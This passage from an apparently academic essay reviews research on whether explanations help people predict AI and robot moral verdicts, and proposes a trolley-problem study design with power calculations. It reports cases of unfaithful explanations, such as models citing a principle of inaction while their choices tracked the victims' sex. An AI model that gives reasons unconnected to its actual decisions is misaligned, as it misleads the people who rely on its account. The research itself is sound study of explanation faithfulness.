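Renaming the categories "Class 1" and "Class 2" prevents a simulator from relying on what it knows about dentists. But Poché and colleagues showed that the best explanation was then one that only revealed which class was which and contained no information about how the program decided.

These simulators seem to have done something close to projection, and moral questions could make it worse. A language model has probably learned from much of the same moral writing as the model it is predicting, so it can often be right by giving its own verdict. A person whose moral views differ from that model's can't rely on this and may need the explanation more. Simulated participants could therefore make a useful explanation look worthless. Mayne and colleagues report a pattern of this kind, in which their best predictor was right 79% of the time without explanations and gained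 5 points with them, while their weakest started at 65% and gained 12.

The simulators that Poché and colleagues tested had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Larger ones might make better use of explanations, though greater ability doesn't guarantee this. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested five simulators, up to the large model Claude Opus 4.8, on models' explanations of their own unusual behaviour or mistakes. Ordinary explanations didn't improve predictions beyond what the transcript alone allowed. After training to explain themselves, the models produced confident, specific claims that were often wrong. These claims improved the weak simulators' predictions but worsened those of the strong ones, perhaps because the strong simulators were more accurate to begin with and so had more accuracy to lose.

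For now, simulated participants seem most useful for preparing a study, for instance by finding questions that are too easy without an explanation. They can't establish how much an explanation would help people.

### Moral questions

Researchers have applied the method to moral judgments, but apparently only with language models as predictors. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt with *ALMANACS*, a benchmark whose twelve topics included ethical reasoning. They concluded that finding an explanation method that reliably helped the predictors remained an open challenge.

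The most informative results come from Mayne and colleagues, who collected explanations from 18 models on seven datasets. Six of the datasets concerned matters such as diagnosing heart disease or predicting who would leave a job. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Averaged across the datasets, every model's explanations helped predict its answers, with normalized gains between 11% and 37%. But the gain was lowest for the moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, and highest for predicting diabetes, at 42.8%. For some models, the moral explanations made predictions worse, with a normalized gain of −30% for Gemma 3 12B.

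Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as GPT-5 or Gemma 3, that had given the same answer. If a model has some special knowledge of its own reasoning, its own explanation should be more useful for predicting its answers. The model's own explanation gave a normalized gain 4.6 points higher on questions about whether breast cancer would return, but only 0.9 points higher on the moral dilemmas. A reader therefore learned almost as much about a model's moral verdicts from another model's explanation.

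They caution that the datasets differ in many ways, so the low moral score may not be due to morality itself. The score may be low because a medical answer often depends on a measurement that the explanation can include, whereas there are respectable moral reasons for nearly any verdict about a runaway car.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to improve explanations by rewarding a model when its reasoning let a simulator predict its answers to altered questions. Two of their datasets came from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions about common sense and justice. They kept only the altered questions on which the model and the simulator gave different answers, so the simulator couldn't succeed by projecting its own answer onto the model. Training helped a lot when the question contained a planted hint, such as a remark that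 a Stanford professor favoured one answer, because the model could learn to report that the hint had influenced it. With more general alterations, prediction accuracy improved by only about 2 points, presumably because it is harder for a model to learn to describe its own moral reasoning than to mention a hint.

### How a false reason misleads a careful reader

In one dilemma that Mayne and colleagues describe, a car carrying four men can either continue ahead into a barrier, killing the men, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The men and women have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both leading models at the time, chose to continue. Claude cited a principle of "not taking active measures to cause direct harm", and GPT-5.2 similarly objected to deliberately steering into pedestrians.

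When the men and women in the dilemma were swapped, both models swerved. A careful reader would have inferred that the models prefer inaction when the numbers are equal, and so would have predicted that they would continue again. In both versions they chose the outcome in which the men died, so the victims' sex seems to have mattered more than the principle of inaction.

Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have affected the results, though chance is less likely to explain why two models from different companies reversed in the same way. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five of their predictors wrongly predict the model's answer to the altered question after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations across the seven datasets met this definition.

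The harm depends on which new cases a study includes. Imagine a model that always appeals to inaction but in fact always spares the women when the numbers are equal. Participants predict 20 new verdicts:

| New cases | What the model does | Reader who believes the explanation | Reader who guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 in which continuing kills men | Continues | 10 correct | About 5 correct |
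| 10 in which continuing kills women | Swerves | 0 correct | About 5 correct |

A researcher who used only the first ten cases would conclude that the explanation had taught people the model's principle perfectly. If the researcher used only the second ten, the most attentive readers would get the lowest scores. A self-rating wouldn't reveal the problem in either case, because the explanation is clear and the principle is respectable.

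Other work suggests that people should be especially wary of the moral reasons models give. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined models' moral justifications using Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, the highest of which appeal to universal principles. It warns that language models write in the style of the highest stages whatever principle they invoke, and that a fluent justification may have no causal connection to the model's answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites an earlier finding that people found models' explanations very convincing, but that how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it helped people predict the model's answers.

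A good prediction score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. The transferred chains of thought in the June study came from a different model, so they can't have been the reasons behind the answers they helped predict. An explanation can help people predict a model's answers, which is what most users need, and still describe the wrong process.

### When the verdicts themselves are unstable

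Even a perfect explanation can't make an inconsistent model fully predictable. If 75% of a model's replies to the same question call an act permissible and the rest call it impermissible, the best strategy is to predict "permissible" every time, which will be right 75% of the time.

Suppose that the model in the first example always gives the same verdict on 60 of the 100 altered dilemmas, but on the other 40 gives its usual verdict only 75% of the time. The highest score anyone can expect is then:

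(60 × 1.00 + 40 × 0.75) / 100 = 90%

The participants who improved from 60% to 72% with the explanations made 40% of the possible gain, because the model's answers varied enough to limit accuracy to 90%. A researcher who asked the model each question only once wouldn't know about this limit and would calculate the gain as 30%, assuming that participants could reach 100%. The researcher would also mark some sensible predictions wrong because the model happened to give its less usual answer.

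Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions many times to estimate the highest accuracy a predictor could reach. Their figures imply that a perfect predictor would be right about 94% of the time for Qwen3 32B and 97% for Gemma 3 27B. Actual predictors given the models' explanations were right about 81% of the time for both. Random variation in the models' answers therefore accounts for less than half of the predictors' errors. These figures cover all seven datasets, and the highest possible accuracy for moral dilemmas alone could be lower.

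Rewording a dilemma can also change a model's answer. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) cites evidence that models change their moral judgments between paraphrases with the same meaning. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) analysed 129,156 judgments by four models. For 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial edits but changed when the story was told from a different point of view. Having the models deliberate explicitly made their verdicts only slightly more stable.

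Somebody who has learned a moral principle will make the same prediction for two tellings of a story from different points of view. If a test includes both tellings of every dilemma, and the model reverses its verdict between them in 38% of cases, she will get one of the two wrong in each of those cases. Her score therefore can't exceed 81% (62% + 19%). To do better, she would have to know how the model's verdicts change with the point of view, which she couldn't learn from a moral principle.

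Some inconsistency may be appropriate. In another dilemma with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 explained that it had chosen "arbitrarily only to fulfill the requirement to choose". If that was true, a reader who understood the explanation would conclude that the next such verdict could go either way. On a yes-or-no test, that reader would have the same expected score as someone who hadn't read the explanation.

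## Comparing the studies and designing a better one

The table lists the eight studies most relevant to whether explanations help people understand a machine's moral reasoning. Three of them either used tasks without moral content or had language models make the predictions, but their methods are useful.

| Study | System | What it explained | Comparison condition | Measure | Answer key | What the result supports |
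| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krarup and colleagues | Robot with one of three ethical principles | Verdict on the lever | Reasons from other principles | Predicted verdicts on the bridge | None, though the definitions nearly supply one | Reasons change predictions |
| Kasenberg and colleagues | Shopping robot | Buying one item and not stealing the other | Vague answers, clumsy wording | Self-rated understanding, trust | None | Clear, full answers make people feel they understand |
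| Wen and colleagues | Robot that refuses commands | The refusal | Refusal without a reason | Self-rated understanding | None | Almost any reason has the same effect |
| *The Power of Justifications* | Robots in norm conflicts | Breaking a norm | Explanation that names no norm | Disapproval, trust | None | Justifications repair trust |
| Landes and colleagues | Language model that gives advice | Moral recommendations | No reasons, absurd reasons | Participants' own judgments | None | Good reasons add little persuasion |
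| Sanneman and colleagues | Reward functions for grids and colours | What each square or colour is worth | Less accurate explanations | Ranking, best path | The reward function | Accurate explanations teach priorities (no moral content) |
| Hong and Roth | GPT-4 | Answers to factual questions | The same people before the explanation | Predicted answers | GPT-4's answers | More confidence, no clear gain in accuracy |
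| Mayne and colleagues | 18 language models | Answers, including moral verdicts | No explanation | Predictions by language models | The models' answers | A small gain on moral dilemmas, for simulated readers |

None of these studies had people predict a machine's moral verdicts, scored the predictions against an answer key, and compared them with predictions people made from a verdict without an explanation. Krarup and colleagues came closest.

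Studies of robots often don't check whether what a robot tells people matches its actual reasoning. Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed eight studies about robots and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. None of the eight made this check, and only two reported at least 100 participants.

### A proposal with five conditions

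The design below is a proposal. Nobody has run it, and its numbers are assumptions or calculations unless they come with a source.

The proposed study uses the three robots from the trolley experiment because their principles are precise enough to determine the correct answers. Participants first read a version of the trolley problem with nobody on the side track, so pulling the lever saves five people and hurts no one. All three robots permit this, each for its own reason, so participants cannot tell from the verdict which principle a robot follows. The usual version, with one person on the side track, can still be used as a test question.

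| Condition | What participants read about the robot's judgment |
| --- | --- |
| No information | Nothing |
| Verdict only | "The man can pull the lever. Doing so is permissible." |
| Uninformative reason | The verdict, "because the robot's moral principle allows this action" |
| Reason, utilitarian | The verdict, "because five saved lives is better than none" |
| Reason, deontological | The verdict, "because pulling a lever is not inherently bad" |
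| Reason, do-no-harm | The verdict, "because pulling the lever causes nobody any harm" |
| Principle | The verdict and the robot's rule, such as "An act is permissible if it causes no bad outcome" |

All four reasons have seven words after "because". A researcher would have to write the do-no-harm reason by hand, because the program that Krarup and colleagues used builds its reasons from the facts that are true at the end. Here it would produce something like "the survival of the five people is not bad".

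The first three conditions use the same text for every robot, so each needs only one group. The reason and principle conditions need one group per robot, which makes nine groups instead of fifteen. Participants who see only the verdict can't know which robot it came from, so the researcher scores their answers three times, once against each robot's key.

Each step up isolates something different:

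- Verdict only, compared with no information, shows what people infer from the verdict. This should be close to nothing here, and a large difference would suggest that the text contains an unintended hint.
- An uninformative reason, compared with the verdict only, shows the effect of reading something that merely looks like a reason. People might read more carefully or feel better informed.
- A real reason, compared with an uninformative one, shows what the content of the reason adds. This is the main comparison.
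- The principle, compared with the reason, shows how much people lose by having to work out the rule from one example.

Because the side track is empty, this design can't measure how much people learn about a robot's principle from its verdict. In everyday use, they can often learn something this way. A researcher could measure this by adding groups that read about the usual lever case.

### Why include an uninformative reason?

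Most studies of AI explanations compare giving an explanation with giving none, according to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018). The survey describes a proposal to use uninformative explanations as the baseline instead, because people tend to respond well to anything that resembles a reason. In one experiment it cites, people complied more readily with a request that came with a reason, even when the reason gave no information.

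*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used this kind of baseline to study how people learn chess tactics. After a mistake in a practice puzzle, participants saw the best move alone, with an uninformative explanation ("This move is the most advantageous") or with an informative one ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). Participants found both kinds of explanation about equally satisfying, but those who read the informative kind did better on later puzzles, which they attempted without help.

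Another way to make an uninformative explanation is to take a real one from a different case. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) did this with explanations of energy forecasts. It found that explanations raised confidence because there was text to read, whatever it contained, and did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. The readers were language models, so people may react differently. The method also wouldn't suit the moral robots, because the utilitarian robot's reason for one verdict, even if shown beside another, would still reveal that the robot compares outcomes.

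### Test items that separate the principles

The researcher has to stipulate the moral values, because the bridge case has no definite answer for the deontological robot until someone decides whether pushing is inherently bad. All nine groups, including the one with no information, would read the same values:

| | Bad (−1) | Neutral (0) | Good (+1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts | Pushing a person, lying | Pulling a lever, doing nothing, keeping quiet, telling the truth | |
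| Facts | A person dies, a pianist plays badly | Someone believes something false, a woman misses a film | A person lives, a pianist plays well, a woman enjoys a film |

The instructions would add that doing nothing does not count as causing what happens next, and that a robot may ignore some of the values.

The pianist and the film come from two items about lying. In one, a pianist will play badly if she knows the hall is full. A friend tells her it is half empty, and she plays well. In the other, a woman asks her brother whether a film is any good. He loved it but says it was dull, so she stays home. If he had told the truth, she would have gone and enjoyed it.

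The utilitarian robot permits the lie to the pianist because it leads to a total of 1 rather than −1, but forbids the lie about the film because it leads to 0 rather than 1. The deontological robot forbids both because lying is inherently bad. The do-no-harm robot permits both because neither lie causes anything with a negative value.

Together with the lever and the bridge, this gives six items. P means permissible and I means impermissible.

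| Robot | Pull the lever, killing one to save five | Push the man | Lie to the pianist | Do nothing at the lever | Pull the lever, killing six to save five | Lie about the film |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | P | P | P | I | I | I |
| Deontological | P | I | I | P | P | I |
| Do-no-harm | I | I | P | P | I | P |

"Do nothing at the lever" refers to the usual case, with one person on the side track.

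With only the four items on the left, someone who always answered "permissible" would get three out of four right for the utilitarian robot. Adding the last two items means that each robot permits three acts and forbids three, so anyone who gives the same answer every time scores 50%.

Three robots can give eight combinations of verdicts on an act (2 × 2 × 2). In two of these, all the robots agree, so the item wouldn't help tell them apart. The table contains each of the other six once. Any two robots therefore disagree on four of the six items, so a participant who mistakes one principle for another gets only two right.

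Participants could still do fairly well without understanding anything about the robot. Someone with ordinary moral views might think it permissible to pull the lever to save five, to lie to the pianist and to leave the lever alone, but wrong to push the man, to kill six to save five or to lie about the film. If she assumes that the robot shares these views, she gets four out of six right for every robot. So a score of 67% might show no understanding, and 50% is not a safe estimate of what uninformed people would score.

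Each of the six items should also appear in an unfamiliar setting, which makes 12 items. For example, a man could open a gate that sends floodwater towards a house with one person in it instead of a house with five. This would make it harder to succeed by remembering what philosophers think about trolleys. Participants should see the items in random order, and the researcher should ask at the end whether they already knew the trolley problem.

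### Participants' own verdicts

To detect projection, the researcher needs to know what participants themselves think about the 12 cases. It isn't obvious when to ask them.

If participants give their own verdicts just before the test, those verdicts may influence their predictions, but if they wait until afterwards, the robot's explanation may already have changed their minds. One participant in the experiment by Venerina and colleagues recalled thinking an option "categorically wrong" until the AI argued that the situation was ambiguous and that saving five people could be right. If reasons persuade people in this way, participants who received reasons will appear to have agreed with the robot all along.

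Asking participants for their own verdicts beforehand seems better, provided there is a gap before the main session. They could give their verdicts a week ahead, mixed in with unrelated questions, and again at the end of the session. The early answers would show where each person disagreed with the robot, and any changes would show whether the explanation had persuaded them. The main drawback is that some people won't come back. If the researcher assigns people to conditions only when they return, these dropouts can't make the groups differ, though they may make the sample less typical.

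Someone who agrees with the robot on eight items and disagrees on four would get these scores:

| Strategy | Correct where she agrees (of 8) | Correct where she disagrees (of 4) | Total (of 12) | Average of the two percentages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies the robot's principle | 8 | 4 | 12 | 100% |
| Gives her own view | 8 | 0 | 8 | 50% |
| Gives the opposite of her own view | 0 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
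| Guesses | 4 | 2 | 6 | 50% |

The average in the last column is a better main score than the total, because projection earns no more than guessing:

score = (share correct where she agrees + share correct where she disagrees) / 2

One limitation is that a committed utilitarian may agree with the utilitarian robot about everything and so have no score. Another is that a participant could predict what she thinks most people would say, and might score above 50% if her own views are unusual. The groups that receive no reason would show how often this happens.

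### Other measures

After the predictions, participants would write down the rule they think the robot follows. People can do this readily, but they may be wrong. One participant in the experiment by Venerina and colleagues, who had heard only an AI's answers, guessed that it might have been instructed to save as many people as possible, but the answers were scripted.

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* proposes coding people's free descriptions of a robot's priorities so that a researcher can score them. For moral principles, two coders who don't know a participant's condition could record whether the rule she describes compares total outcomes, whether it classifies acts as good or bad in themselves, and whether it separates causing harm from allowing it. They could also apply her rule to the 12 cases. If it gives different answers from hers, she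 probably used some other method to make her predictions.

Participants would rate their confidence in each prediction, from "I'm guessing" to "I'm certain". *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) allows for cases where an explanation gives people no basis for inferring what a model would answer. In Hong and Roth's experiment, one participant wrote that they were "not sure" what the robot would think after a condition changed, but still had to choose an answer. Confidence ratings would record this uncertainty without letting people skip hard items.

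A week later, participants would predict verdicts on new cases without seeing the explanation again. Even in the main session, the explanation should disappear before the test, because someone who has understood a moral principle should be able to use it without the text. Sanneman and colleagues showed their heat map on the same screen as the questions, which makes sense for a robot that displays its priorities while people work with it.

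Krarup and colleagues asked participants to tick a box to confirm that they had "read and understood" the robot's judgment. A question about the text would be a better check. Shymanski and colleagues at first paid a bonus only for puzzles solved without errors, but people stopped trying after a mistake, so the researchers switched to deducting 20% of a puzzle's bonus per mistake. The moral test could avoid this problem by paying a small bonus for each correct prediction.

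### Analysing the answers

Twelve answers from one person contain less information than answers from twelve people, because someone who has grasped the principle will tend to get them all right. The analysis has to allow for this. A mixed-effects model does so by giving each participant and each item its own adjustment:

log-odds of a correct answer = condition + robot + (condition × robot) + participant + item

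The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong. The participant term allows some people to be better at the test than others, and the item term allows some cases to be harder. The term in brackets lets the effect of a reason vary between robots. The model should also include whether the participant disagreed with the robot about the item, and give agreement and disagreement equal weight, as the main score does. Lukassen and colleagues used similar models for both accuracy and confidence, with an adjustment for each test case.

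The researcher also needs to decide in advance what would count as no effect. Lukassen and colleagues treated differences of up to about 5 percentage points as too small to matter. In their first experiment, accuracy was 36% when the language models had only basic information and 39% when they also had an explanation and the data behind it. The difference was far from significant, but even with 720 judgments, the analysis gave only about a 35% probability that the true effect was small enough to ignore. A study that finds no significant benefit from moral explanations could easily be just as inconclusive.

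Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data. The checklist in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* recommends a pilot study, and it recommends preregistration to guard against trying analyses until one gives a significant result. This design has nine groups and several measures, so there are many analyses to try. The plan should name the comparison between a real and an uninformative reason as the main test. It should also specify which participants to exclude and how to handle people who already knew the trolley problem, because the robot-head pilot study by Stellmach and Lindner showed how much that choice can change a p value.

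### How many participants?

Suppose that people who read an uninformative reason get an item right 50% of the time, and people who read a real reason 65% of the time. This useful but modest effect could arise if 30% of the people who read the real reason grasped the principle and the rest guessed (0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 50%).

For an 80% chance of detecting this difference on one item, at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

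(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.15² ≈ 167 people.

The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A slightly more exact formula gives 170 people per group. With 40 per group, roughly the size of the groups in the trolley experiment, the chance of detecting the difference would be only about 28%.

Nine groups of 170 make 1,530 people. If 15% don't return after the first session, the researcher has to start with 1,800. Krarup and colleagues paid £1.50 for about ten minutes. At that rate, paying 1,530 people for half an hour would cost about £6,900, plus the recruitment website's fees and payment for the delayed test.

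Using 12 items reduces the number of people needed, though not by a factor of 12. If 30% of people get everything right and the others guess, two answers from the same person have a correlation of about 0.23. Twelve answers are then worth about as much as 3.4 independent ones:

12 / (1 + 11 × 0.23) ≈ 3.4

Fifty people per group might be enough to detect a difference of 15 percentage points, but I would plan for 170 to detect one of roughly 8 points.

 

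The larger groups are worth keeping because the effect may be smaller than 15 points, people will drop out before the delayed test, and the main score relies heavily on the few items where a participant disagrees with the robot. Testing the three robots separately also requires a stricter significance threshold. Dividing 5% by three raises the number of people needed per group for a single item from 170 to about 225.

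More participants can't make up for a narrow set of cases. If all 12 cases happen to suit one kind of explanation, testing 10,000 people will only give a more precise estimate of that explanation's advantage on those 12 cases.

### What the design gives up

The proposed test is artificial because it gives participants the robot's values, such as −1 for lying and 0 for false beliefs. People who use a care robot at home don't have this information, and much of their difficulty is in guessing what the robot counts as a lie or as harm. Good scores would show that people can apply the robot's principle once they know how it classifies the facts, but they might do much worse at home.

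The sheet could also give hints, since a participant who reads that lying is inherently bad may start thinking like a deontologist, whatever the robot has told her. Every group reads the same sheet, so this can't explain a difference between groups by itself, but it could make one robot's reason easier to interpret than another's. A few extra items without stipulated values would help show how much the sheet matters. The researcher could ask participants how they think the robot classifies each act, then score their predictions against both the robot's real classification and the one they assumed.

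Stating the principle, however, may turn the test into one of reading comprehension. If a participant has just read that an act is permissible when it causes no bad outcome, and the sheet tells her that the lie to the pianist causes none, she can answer by combining the two sentences. The delayed test makes this harder, but she could still pass by remembering the one sentence that states the principle.

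The condition is still useful because it helps show where people have difficulty. If people who read the principle score 95% and people who read a reason score 65%, the difficulty is in inferring the principle, and designers should consider having the robot state it. If the principle group scores only 70%, people are having trouble applying the principle, and a better reason for a single verdict probably won't help much. Krarup and colleagues suggest that robots with more complicated principles may need to explain them explicitly.

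This remedy works only for systems that have a principle to state, and a language model may not have one. For language models, the researcher would have to use the model's own answers to repeated questions as the answer key. The researcher would also have to either drop the principle condition or treat the stated principle as one more explanation to test.

### Would people read the explanation?

In all the conditions so far, participants have to read whatever the researcher gives them, but people outside an experiment can ignore an explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, Hüholt (2026) reports two preregistered experiments, conducted with three co-authors, on whether people choose to open explanations of moral decisions.

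Participants read about a self-driving car that couldn't avoid an accident. In the moral version, people would get hurt whatever the car did, while in the neutral version the accident would only damage property. Participants said what they would do, then saw the AI's decision and were offered a more detailed explanation. The explanation was free, and declining it saved no time because everyone had to wait a minute and a half either way.

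In the experiment with 393 participants, 85% opened the explanation of a moral decision and 88% opened the explanation of a neutral one, which is not a significant difference. Participants expected the moral explanation to make them more anxious, but this expectation didn't measurably reduce how many opened it. Curiosity predicted whether participants opened an explanation much better than expected anxiety did.

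In that experiment, the AI agreed with participants more often in the moral version, which made the two versions hard to compare. The follow-up with 492 participants therefore balanced agreement and disagreement. The table shows how many opened the explanation:

| | AI agreed with the participant | AI disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral decision | 84.9% | 87.4% |
| Neutral decision | 78.8% | 91.3% |

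People did not generally avoid explanations of moral decisions they disagreed with, but those who most wanted to defend their own judgment were less likely to open one. When the AI disagreed with participants, each extra point on a seven-point scale of this motivation was associated with about 55% lower odds of opening the explanation, after accounting for how much they wanted an accurate understanding. The association was weaker when the AI agreed, although this difference was not quite significant (p = .069). Participants were also more defensive in the moral version.

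These results come from people's ratings of their own motives, so they don't establish that defensiveness caused anyone to skip the explanation. If it did, studies that make everyone read the explanation could overstate how much explanations help in practice. People who would otherwise predict a robot's decisions wrongly from their own views have the most to learn from its reason, and some of them may be the least willing to read it.

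The high opening rates are probably also a best case. Each participant saw one unfamiliar decision and had nothing else to do for a minute and a half. Someone whose care robot offers its twentieth explanation of the day may well ignore it.

The proposed study could include this choice by adding, for each robot, a group of participants who see the verdict and a button that opens the reason. With 170 people in each group, the total would rise from 1,530 to 2,040. The waiting time should be the same for everyone, as in Hüholt's experiments.

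The researcher should compare everyone who got the button with the group that saw only the verdict. Comparing people who pressed the button with people who didn't would be misleading, because the first group would probably already be more curious and careful. If reading the reason adds 15 percentage points to accuracy, offering it adds about 13 points when 86% of people open it and 3 points when 20% do. Both figures assume that the explanation would help the people who skip it as much as the people who read it. The researcher could test this in the groups with forced exposure by measuring defensiveness before anyone reads the robot's reason.
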